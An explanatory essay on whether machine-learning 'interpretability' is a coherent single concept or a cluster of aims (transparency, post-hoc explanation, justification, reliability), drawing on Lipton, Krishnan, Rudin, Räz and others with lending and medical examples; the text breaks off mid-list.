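# Is "interpretability" one concept or several aims for different audiences?

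## What people ask for when they ask that a model be interpretable

Researchers, doctors, regulators and users ask for artificial intelligence (AI) models to be interpretable, especially neural networks, the kind of model behind today's image classifiers and chatbots. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) define interpretability, very roughly, as the degree to which people understand a machine-learning system or have insight into it. Many writers use "explainability" for the same thing. There is little agreement beyond this, and philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether everyone who asks for interpretability is asking for the same thing.

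The requests sound different from one audience to another. A doctor using a diagnostic program wants to know whether to rely on it for a particular patient. Someone who has been refused a bank loan wants to know the reasons, and perhaps to contest them. When courts use algorithms to predict whether an offender will reoffend, the worry is racial discrimination, and Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an accuracy score offers little assurance about that. A regulator needs something that non-experts can read and act on, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that deep insight for a handful of researchers is the wrong measure for that purpose.

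Scientists often want to learn what the network has learned. *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand. The same report describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to address this problem by having chess grandmasters solve board puzzles that embodied concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, but it was hard to judge how completely they had understood the ideas.

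### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. The *input* must first become a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. The calculation then runs through a series of *layers*, each made up of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule before passing one number on. If a neuron receives 0.2 and 0.9, and its weights are 1.5 and −1, the sum is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. A common rule turns every negative sum into zero, so the neuron passes on 0.

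The last layer produces the *output*. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses the example of a network that classifies mammograms. The network passes the image through 18 layers and outputs a probability for each of four categories of breast tissue, from fatty to dense. The program then picks the most probable category. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text.

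Developers set a neural network's weights through a training procedure, which runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights so that the output moves closer to the right answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In a traditional rule-based program, by contrast, programmers specify in advance how the program will decide.

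Even so, anyone who has the network can read every number in it. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (the weights and the network's other adjustable numbers), for anyone to download. Reading them at one per second would take over 31,000 years, but a computer can look up any of them immediately. Researchers who have the weights can also compute the output for any input, change any number inside the network as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to being a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will, but they add that understanding remains elusive.

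The difficulty is partly the length of the computation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called computer simulations opaque when they contain too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time, and Beisbart and Räz observe that deep networks are opaque in this sense too. The file also has no labels showing that a certain weight has to do with tumours or with grammar, and scientists cannot easily match the activity of neurons to features that people recognise in the data.

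Using a smaller network does not necessarily solve this problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method that uses a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

### Explanation, understanding and their neighbours

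Several words do duty for one another in this debate, and much of the argument depends on keeping them apart.

An *explanation* connects something to be explained (the explanandum) with something that explains it (the explanans). Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. The explanans is the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, together with the fact that someone has brought a magnet near. The movement follows from these by deduction. Other explanations use probabilities, causes or mechanisms. Erasmus and colleagues argue that an account can be an explanation even if its reader doesn't understand it, and they conclude that neural networks are already explainable, no matter how complex they become.

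*Understanding* is what a person gains by grasping an explanation, and it varies from person to person. The engineer who built the mammogram network may follow an account of its layers that means nothing to the radiologist who uses it. Some philosophers also tie understanding to an ability. Someone who understands the bearing, for example, can say roughly what a weaker magnet would do without working through the equations. Because understanding depends on the person, a request for it is incomplete without a specified *audience*, the people the explanation is for.

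*Justification* consists of reasons that show a decision to be right or permissible. In the case of the refused loan, a complete record of how the applicant's income and debts passed through the weights would explain the low score, but the applicant could still ask whether the refusal was fair. Beisbart and Räz write that the right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, mentioned in the 2016 version of European data-protection law, is arguably aimed at justification, because the people affected want the reasons for the decision and do not need a full scientific account of the software. Giving those reasons still takes some explanation of how the decision came about, but it is possible to provide much of the justification with little of the explanation.

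*Reliability* is how often a system gives correct results under stated conditions, and testing establishes it. The conditions matter. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and rated those who also had asthma as safer. In the hospital's records, patients with asthma did have a lower risk, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of it and the prediction would have stopped being true. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

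*Transparency* means that a person can inspect a model and follow how it works. The usual example is a short decision tree in which one branch takes all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, the next divides them by age, and so on until the tree reaches a prediction. A nurse could work through such a tree by hand for a new patient. The ability to work out a model's output from its input in this way is called *simulatability*.

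When a model is not easy to follow, researchers may settle for a *post-hoc explanation*, which is produced after training. For example, a program that has classified a tumour as malignant might show the doctor the earlier tumours it treats as most similar. This can be useful, and doctors themselves cite past cases to support a treatment plan. However, it does not explain how the program reached its answer, and Lipton warns that developers who tune such explanations to please readers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

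*Mechanistic interpretability*, a term from recent research, is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for it, by which researchers understand a network's decision-making to the extent that knowing its mechanisms lets them predict the network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

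Single neurons are the obvious parts to study, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common response is to train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, on the first network's activity, which at a given layer is a list of *D* numbers. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how the autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one of *K* numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then approximates the original list from the few that are not. Training rewards close reconstruction from few nonzero numbers. Researchers then look at the inputs that make each of the *K* numbers largest, hoping to find something they can name.

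### From credit scores to language models

Interpretable machine learning goes back at least to the early 1990s, according to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Early demand came from fields where a wrong decision has serious consequences and somebody has to answer for it. The credit-scoring company FICO, for instance, cited interpretability as a reason for choosing logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. As neural networks spread into medicine, lending and criminal justice, critics began to examine the demand itself. Lipton argued in 2016 that the word covers several distinct ideas, some about transparency and some about post-hoc explanation. Rudin objected in 2018 to explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high, and urged people to build models they can follow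 from the start. In 2020 Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* proposed restating the debates in terms of the ends that interpretability serves, and Erasmus and colleagues replied the same year with a definition. The research questions had also changed. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish early work on models that are simple by design, later work on why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. Much mechanistic work now studies language models, and its aims are changing again. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can attack directly. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a similar turn at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from a long-term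 programme of fully understanding networks towards safety work likely to produce benefits within about 18 months.

### Three questions

The definitions in circulation give reason to doubt that "interpretability" names one thing. Beisbart and Räz compare two. Gilpin and colleagues require a description of a system's internals that people can understand. Murdoch and colleagues require relevant knowledge, drawn from a model, about relationships that the data contain or the model has learned. Somebody could satisfy the second definition by using a network to discover a fact about a disease, without understanding the network's internals. Usage has not settled since. Zhong (2026) reports in *GFGE* that some authors separate interpretability from explainability and others treat them as synonyms. One attempt to end the confusion, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), offers a general definition,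 although Murphy had earlier claimed that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will.

More explicit goals might replace the request for interpretability. Instead of an interpretable model, a hospital might ask for error rates on patients like its own and for reasons that a doctor can give to a patient. If it got both, it is not obvious what would be missing, and Krishnan thinks that in many cases nothing would be.

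The first question is about whether the concept is coherent, and the second is about whether it is useful. Beisbart and Räz rightly treat the meaning and the value of interpretability as separate tasks for philosophers, because answering one question doesn't settle the other. A concept can be precise but useless, like "the share of a network's weights whose last digit is 7", or vague but indispensable, like "healthy" in medicine. Krishnan argues that the word "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning and that people can use algorithms responsibly without interpretability, and a reader might accept either claim and reject the other. A good definition would answer the complaint about meaning, but it would not show a hospital why it should want interpretability.

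*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with how much uncertainty. Two claims about progress from autumn 2026 show why this matters. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, wrote in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center answered that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). Taken at face value, the two claims differ by a factor of thousands. But a neuron may count as understood once someone recognises what activates it, or only once someone can predict what the network will do with its signal,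 and how far the two researchers disagree depends on which standard each is using.

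## The argument that interpretability has no single meaning

When Lipton surveyed machine-learning papers in 2016, he found many that called a model interpretable but few that explained what this meant. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons and pointed to different properties when they claimed to have it, so he concluded that they had no shared definition, even an unwritten one. In his view, the term was ill-defined, and claims that used it had a "quasi-scientific character".

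The reasons on his list are trust, causality, the transfer of a model to new conditions, information for human decision-makers, and fairness. He does find that they have one thing in common, which is that the usual tests don't fully measure them. Those tests compare a model's predictions with the right answers, so anyone who has the scores and still asks for an interpretation must want something more. An employer, for instance, may want a hiring program to be ethical and legal as well as good at finding productive staff, but can't directly train it to be ethical or legal. This common feature is of limited use to a developer, because knowing that something is missing isn't enough to know what to supply.

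The reasons can also conflict. Lipton mentions that borrowers can improve their credit ratings by regularly requesting higher credit limits without spending more. They are no better able to repay, so the rating becomes a worse guide to whether they will. An applicant may want to know how the rating works in order to raise it, and the lender may want to keep it secret to prevent that. Lipton also warns that using transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care, if those models predict less well.

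### The properties that go by the name

Lipton sorts the properties into transparency and post-hoc explanation, then divides each further. Transparency can apply to a whole model, its parts or its training procedure.

For a whole model, the property is simulatability, and Lipton adds that a person must be able to work through the calculation in reasonable time. A model can be large even when each calculation is short. A decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in, but a single prediction requires only twenty answers. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, although people's abilities are limited enough that they can't disagree very widely about it. He concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, since a long list of rules or a linear model with many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact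 neural network.

*Decomposability* requires that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) have an intuitive explanation. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, seems to meet this standard easily, because people can read each weight as the strength of the link between an input and the outcome. But Lipton warns that the weights are fragile and can change with the choice of inputs. His example is flu vaccination, and invented numbers can show the problem. Suppose that vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% among old people and from 2% to 1% among young people. Of 1,000 vaccinated people, 800 are old. Of 1,000 unvaccinated people, only 200 are. Then 82 of the vaccinated people and 56 of the unvaccinated people will get flu. A model without age among its inputs will give vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine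 caused flu. If the developers add age, the weight turns negative.

A reader may learn little even from a stable weight. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) gives the example of a large weight on a feature that has the same value 95% of the time. The feature adds the same amount to nearly everybody's score, so it can't explain why most people's scores differ from one another.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. In 2016 Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, still considered it an open question why training deep networks finds good solutions instead of getting stuck at poor ones.

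Post-hoc explanations leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Lipton describes four common kinds, including text and visualisation. For text, Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to put the strategy into words. They trained the second model on explanations from human players, so its sentences could sound right but have little to do with why the first model acted as it did. For visualisation, Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images to increase the activity of chosen parts of a network. Dog faces appeared all over the images, probably because the network had learned from so many photographs of animals.

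Local explanations, the third kind, explain one prediction at a time. A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Rudin adds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a map doesn't show what the network does with the part it marks. She shows maps for one photograph in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. The last kind is explanation by example, such as the program that shows a doctor similar tumours.

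### How two models can change places

The differences between these properties matter more because the properties don't always occur together. Many people say that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, for example, but Lipton shows that this depends on which property they mean.

Two invented medical models show how the more interpretable model can depend on the standard used. One is linear and multiplies the activity of each of 20,000 genes by its own weight. The other is a tiny neural network that feeds ten blood measurements into five neurons and combines the results into a score. The network is easier to simulate because it needs only 55 multiplications, which someone with a pencil could finish in about nine minutes at ten seconds each. The linear model would take over 55 hours at the same pace. But the linear model is more decomposable because each weight belongs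 to a named gene, whereas each neuron responds to a mixture of ten measurements that may not correspond to anything a doctor has a word for.

In practice decomposability can favour the network. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, and Lipton cites his own work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical records as an example. A network can usually work from raw or lightly processed data, so at least its inputs mean something to the reader. It also learns internal representations that researchers can visualise or use to find similar cases, which gives it an advantage for some post-hoc explanations. The linear model still has the advantage in algorithmic transparency.

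A year later, Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) made the same point by comparing a linear model with a human decision-maker. The linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, and it might give verbal explanations if somebody added a post-hoc technique, but it doesn't explain which processes in the world its predictions depend on. By contrast, nobody can step through the workings of a doctor's brain, but the doctor can say why a patient needs an operation and what would happen without one.

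The essay's title is a line that Lipton attributes to a typical researcher, who says that doctors refuse to accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton complains that few people who repeat such lines have asked doctors what they want. Some demands may also be impossible to meet. If critics of automated lending want a decision-maker that understands what a loan is, he argues, no interpretation technique will make an ordinary predictive model meet that demand. In both essays, he recommends that authors choose a definition of interpretability and defend it. They can show directly that a model is transparent in some stated sense. If they offer post-hoc explanations, they should state the objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

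### Krishnan on what there is to understand

For Lipton, "simulatable" has a definite meaning. Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability*, criticizes the simpler definition many people use, that an interpretable algorithm is one people can understand. It is unclear what it means to understand an algorithm, and whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the internal process that led to it, or the reasons that justify it.

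A person can have one kind of explanation and still lack another. Someone who has been refused a loan can understand the prediction "likely to default" and still object. Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?* describes a hypothetical lender whose algorithm uses sock colour because it correlates with default. The applicant may know how the algorithm works and still find the refusal baffling, because they don't know why sock colour and default are correlated. Other applicants say they have had no explanation when they actually lack a justification.

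Krishnan emphasizes this difference most. She writes that the causal process inside a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". She compares it to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. Even if the account were complete and true, the questioner would still not know whether there was any good reason for the answer.

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* extends the point to models that are simple enough to read. It argues that a doctor who can inspect every part of such a model can tell how it would treat any patient, but that this knowledge doesn't justify accepting its decision about a particular patient, except by coincidence. That seems too strong, because inspection can at least take a justification away. A doctor who saw that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of safety, and who knew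 why, would have good grounds not to use it for deciding who needs urgent care. Those grounds would depend both on seeing how the model works and on medical knowledge that the model doesn't contain.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) tries to describe a network's workings as reasons from the start. It treats each neuron as a reason that favours certain propositions with a certain strength. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the method might find that a neuron favours some proposition with strength 2.36. If this works, the causal account takes the form of an argument, though not necessarily a good one. A neuron in the pneumonia model could strongly favour "low risk" whenever the patient has asthma, which would be a terrible reason for delaying treatment. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, accordingly treat justifiability as a separate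 property, the ability of an algorithm to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. "Understanding" here refers to the correctness of the decision rather than the workings of the algorithm.

Krishnan also concludes that without an adequate account of interpretability, computer scientists can't judge whether a technical property captures it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) illustrates the difficulty. It measures how hard it is, in the mathematical sense, for a computer to answer questions that someone might ask about a model's decisions. Under standard assumptions, the questions were easier for a relative of the decision tree than for basic neural networks, which fits the usual opinion that the tree-like model is more interpretable. The paper presents these results as a study of how well a formal notion matches what it calls folklore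 wisdom, and doesn't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

Checking a formal measure of interpretability against the folklore that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks is a sensible way to begin. People calibrated thermometers before anyone had a good theory of heat, but they already knew that boiling water is hotter than ice. Lipton disputes the folklore ranking, since the order depends on which property is compared. A measure that agrees with the folklore might therefore capture interpretability or only one popular sense of it, and the agreement can't show which. Krishnan is right about this case, though her objection would lose its force if the measure's designers named the sense they wanted to measure.

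She questions the importance and coherence of interpretability, but says she has no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### From many definitions to no concept

Readers sometimes take these arguments to show that the concept is incoherent. To get there, the reasoning would have to run as follows:

1. Authors define interpretability differently and want it for different purposes.
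2. The properties they name can come apart, so that a model may gain one while losing another.
3. The word by itself therefore picks out no single property.
4. A bare statement that a model is interpretable is therefore neither true nor false until its author adds a definition.
5. There is therefore no coherent concept of interpretability.

Lipton's survey and comparisons support everything up to the claim about bare statements. The last step, from incomplete statements to an incoherent concept, is weak. "The town is nearby" is neither true nor false until someone says what the town is near, but nobody infers that distance is incoherent. To establish incoherence, a critic would have to show that the problem remains after authors fill in what they left out. Lipton expects the opposite, since he tells authors to fill it in. Krishnan claims in the abstract that the terms lack precise meanings,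 which is a weaker charge than incoherence. Erasmus and colleagues reply that even if opaque algorithms have other remedies, as Krishnan thinks, it doesn't follow that people should stop trying to define interpretability. They see the confusion of terms as a reason to continue.

What authors should do depends on why "interpretability" has several uses. The word might be ambiguous, like "bank", which means the side of a river or a place to keep money. In that case, two words would serve better than one, and authors could drop "interpretability" without losing anything.

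Vagueness can't be the whole problem with "interpretability". A vague word like "tall" has one meaning but no sharp cutoff. Simulatability is vague in this way, since nobody can say how many minutes are reasonable, and researchers could fix that by setting a limit. But wherever people set the cutoff for "tall", the shorter of two people never becomes the taller, whereas the gene model and the small network do switch order in interpretability.

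A looser possibility is that "interpretability" has a cluster of overlapping uses, like the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, "game". Chess resembles football in some ways and patience in others, though there may be no feature that all games share. Rudin's account of interpretable models fits this pattern. She says that such a model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the field. It might use few factors, or its output might always rise when a certain input rises. Using few factors helps in some fields but not in others, which is why she thinks there can never be a single definition. In the 2018 version of his first essay, Lipton likewise finds it unclear which common properties unite the techniques.

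"Interpretability" may instead stand for one relation whose terms people leave unstated, as "nearby" does. The full relation is that someone understands something well enough for some purpose. Changing what is to be understood can reverse which of two models is more interpretable, just as moving from Paris to Rome can change which of two towns is closer. Lipton's reversals therefore rule out mere vagueness, but they are no evidence that the word has several meanings rather than one meaning with unstated terms.

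Most of his list fits a relation of this kind. Simulatability concerns understanding a whole calculation, decomposability its parts, algorithmic transparency the training, and a local explanation a single output. Rudin's discussion of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, adds another term to the relation, the person who is to understand. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if it weren't a trade secret, so the same program may be clear to the company that owns it and opaque to the defendant. Two things on the list fit badly. A commentary that imitates human players may give no understanding of the model, however much readers like it, and a bank can justify a refusal while explaining little of how its system works. It seems better to use a separate word for justification, at least.

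### The pluralist reply

Räz accepts that there are several kinds of interpretability and tries to classify them. He divides machine learning into the part of the world that people want to predict, the data drawn from it, the function that maps inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the procedure that trains the model. Each kind of interpretability has a type, defined by which parts are used to explain and which part is explained. A saliency map uses the model to explain one output. Research on why networks do well on new data uses the model and its training to explain the function. A tester who can't see inside the model can feed it new data and use the results to explain how the function behaves. A scientist who uses a network to learn about a disease wants to explain something in the world, partly by using the model.

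This scheme can expose mistakes that the single word "interpretability" hides. Someone refused a loan may not want the model's inner workings explained, but may still need them as part of the explanation of the refusal, and testing the model from outside might not be enough. People sometimes overlook this need when they say that the applicant has no interest in the inner workings.

The type doesn't settle everything. Räz adds that a question often contains a contrast. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused, when I could have been accepted?" may want to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision. That answer is useless if the question is why the bank used this model and not another. Räz notes that a list of small changes takes the model for granted, when the applicant may have reason to challenge the model itself.

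According to Räz, people can ask different questions about a model, but they can't freely decide what counts as an answer, so pluralism does not make everything interpretable in some sense. If an applicant asks which small changes would reverse a decision, only facts about the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal can answer the question, even if a soothing sentence would satisfy the applicant. Beisbart and Räz similarly hold that different people care about different aspects of interpretability, but whether someone has properly addressed a given aspect is a matter of objective fact.

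Räz hopes researchers will settle on a limited set of reasonable requests and a limited set of acceptable answers to each, which he calls a heterogeneous theory. He admits that nobody has identified these sets. For now, pluralism answers the charge of incoherence by agreeing with Lipton that the word "interpretability" is too vague on its own. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) aims for more unity. It starts from a single relation between a model and a user, who may want to simulate, verify, control or debug the model, and requires the two to share a vocabulary.

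### Whether two words would be better than one

Rudin proposes reserving "interpretable" for models that people can follow because of how they are built. An "explanation" of a black box is usually a separate, simpler model that imitates the original, and she thinks calling it an explanation is misleading. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original.

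Rudin's main example is COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS's predictions, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can predict well by using race even if the original never does. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations. She suggests calling these imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

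The example is convincing, but the general argument proves less than she says, because it applies only to explanations meant to reproduce everything a model does. A partial explanation can be much shorter than the model and still be faithful to the part it describes. For example, "This model never uses the applicant's race" could be completely true of a model with a billion parameters.

Rudin's vocabulary would also help more if other people defined the words the same way. The US standards agency NIST ties interpretation to meaning in context and explanation to how a system is implemented. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. If a regulator required an "explainable" model without defining the word, a company could comply in the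 common sense by attaching a second model that imitates the first, the kind of imitation Rudin objects to. A reader who followed NIST would instead expect an account of the implementation.

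## The argument that explicit goals can replace interpretability

Krishnan's second complaint, in the later part of *Against Interpretability*, would stand even if everyone agreed on what "interpretability" means. She asks why people want it, and argues that many who describe a "black box problem" want something further, such as a justified decision or one free of discrimination. They could name that goal without mentioning interpretability, and they might reach it without doing anything like interpreting an algorithm. Anyone who insists on interpretability has then mistaken one possible solution for the problem. If residents couldn't get to work and a town council described the problem as a shortage of buses, it would make the same mistake and might never consider trains or cycle lanes.

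Krishnan allows for exceptions, since she makes this claim about "many cases" and wants people to restate their debates "where possible". *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports that a growing number of researchers held a harsher view, that interpretability poorly supports the goals people want it for. For example, an applicant may learn exactly how a bank's model scored her and still find nobody at the bank who can change the decision.

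### What would take its place

Beisbart and Räz list three goals from Krishnan's paper: justifying models, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining human judgement with a model's. Her general argument implies that each can be pursued without interpretability.

The justification people need for a model's decision depends on who they are. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model can look at its record, just as people rely on their eyesight without knowing how the brain processes light. A borrower affected by a model's decision needs reasons that make the decision acceptable, and a good record doesn't supply all of them. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that organisations publish what an algorithm is for, how well it serves that purpose and what evidence they have. They criticise reliance on post-hoc explanations such as "you would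 have got the loan with £2,000 more income", which they think can mislead the public about the values built into a model. A creditworthy person whom the model wrongly refuses may find the published document an inadequate answer, but most people accept roughly the same answer when an examination board gives it to a good student who had a bad day.

To detect discrimination, people can often examine the data and the results. In 2015 users found that Google's image software often labelled black people as gorillas. *EIS II*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, cites Krishnan's observation that the training data contained strikingly few black people. Anyone with access to the photographs could have discovered this by looking through them, without knowing how neural networks work.

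The third goal comes up when a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the model thinks it is cancer. The hospital could compare how often each has been right about similar patients. If the model is right about 90% of patients with pale skin and 70% of patients with dark skin, and the dermatologist is right about 80% of both, the hospital knows to follow the model for pale skin and the dermatologist for dark skin. But Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, worries about rare diseases and borderline cases, where a clinician who doesn't know what the model relied on can't tell when to override it. Comparing past accuracy is the weakest of the three replacements, because doctors often most need guidance in the cases with the fewest precedents.

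### A lending model with two possible insides

Krishnan's argument looks strongest when applied to discrimination. Suppose a bank's model has assessed 1,400 people who would have repaid a loan.

| | Creditworthy applicants | Wrongly refused | Share wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Group B | 600 | 120 | 20% |

A creditworthy person from group B is twice as likely to be turned away. Nobody had to look inside the model to find this out, and a regulator could order the bank to fix it without knowing whether the decisions come from a neural network or a clerk following written rules. The table is hard to fill in because a bank doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants the model rejected or find evidence from another lender.

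The bank must also decide which measure to make equal. Suppose it relaxes its standard for group B until it wrongly refuses only 60 people, or 10%. It now accepts 540 creditworthy people from group B and perhaps 135 who will default, so 80% of its group B borrowers repay. If it accepts 720 creditworthy people and 80 defaulters from group A, 90% of those borrowers repay. The groups now have equal rates of wrongful refusal but different rates of repayment. When groups differ in how often they repay, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every measure of this kind. Replacing "interpretability" with "non-discrimination" therefore leaves a term that needs defining just as much, but it leads to questions that a bank can answer with numbers.

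Two different models could both produce the original table. The income model refuses people whose monthly income varies a lot, and the postcode model refuses people who live near the harbour. In the bank's records, the people with irregular incomes are seasonal workers who all live near the harbour, and nobody else lives there, so the two models refuse exactly the same people. No breakdown of these results, however fine, would distinguish the models.

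The difference still matters to applicants, courts and the bank. An applicant refused by the income model could send two years of bank statements to show that her earnings even out, whereas one refused by the postcode model would have to move house. A court might accept irregular income as a fair reason for caution but object to a postcode that stands in for group membership. The bank could fix the income model by averaging incomes over a longer period, and the postcode model by deleting the postcode. The models' error rates may also diverge later. If rents rise and salaried families from group B move to the harbour, the next 600 creditworthy applicants from that group might include 30 with irregular incomes and 300 with harbour postcodes. The income model would then wrongly refuse 5% of them and the postcode model 50%.

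A defender of Krishnan can reasonably reply that the bank could invent pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode and see whether the decision changes. This would distinguish the models without anyone looking inside them. So the example shows a limit of one table and the records behind it, but not of testing in general.

However, the tester has to think of testing the postcode. A model with 80 inputs has 3,160 pairs of inputs and 82,160 groups of three, and it might react only to a particular combination. A tester who could see that the model relies heavily on the harbour postcodes would know which applications to invent. They could then use what they saw inside the model to choose tests, and use the tests to check whether they had understood it correctly.

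### Reliability as the rival goal

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that patients have more reason to care whether something works than whether their doctor knows how. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) takes both examples from him.

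According to Grote, London argues that medicine and machine learning both produce powerful tools before anyone understands the causes involved. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, causal explanations are often misleading. London concludes that hospitals should judge a model as they judge other treatments, preferably by randomised trials, and that opacity is no reason to reject a model that does well.

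Medical history supports the claim about misleading explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but a series of trials showed it was false. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some compensating benefit to patients.

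On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as safer was sound, and the mistake was using it to decide who needs urgent care, which nobody had tested it on. That seems right, but someone has to notice that the question has changed, and a readable rule linking asthma to lower risk makes that easier.

Grote praises London for insisting on outcomes that matter to patients, but thinks the comparison with drugs fails when a model is used in a new hospital. Doctors can often apply a drug trial's results to ordinary practice if the trial included enough of the relevant kinds of patient. A model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city that uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. One model detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images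 because of poor lighting.

A model can also get a high score for bad reasons. Grote describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Testing them on more X-rays from the same source would presumably have produced the same high scores, since those X-rays would have contained the same clues. Randomisation makes the comparison between two groups of patients fair, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the result still holds only for the conditions of the trial. The result is also an average, and Grote points out that a good average may not establish whether the model is reliable for a particular patient.

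He calls transparency neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to perform well in new places, and he doesn't conclude that hospitals must have interpretable models. Developers could train on more varied data or remove the misleading clues, but he doubts that either would be enough alone, because medical datasets are small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and there are usually too many clues to remove.

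Grote agrees with Krishnan that opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose, but he still favours interpretability and prefers networks with interpretable parts built in. His main example is a mammogram reader by Barnett and colleagues that compares suspicious areas with typical ones, using markings made by radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the model about 0.84. Grote admits that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, and that nobody had yet established whether the design reduces doctors' errors. His preference is therefore reasonable but unproven. It does show that someone can put goals first, as Krishnan asks, and still want interpretability.

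#### Computational reliabilism

London judges a model mainly by its results. In another version of the argument, how the model produced them also matters. This version draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In 2018 Durán and Formanek defended a "computational reliabilism" for computer simulations, which are often opaque too. Durán and Jongsma applied the idea to medical AI in 2021.

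According to Grote, Durán and Jongsma name four things that can justify a clinician in believing a model:

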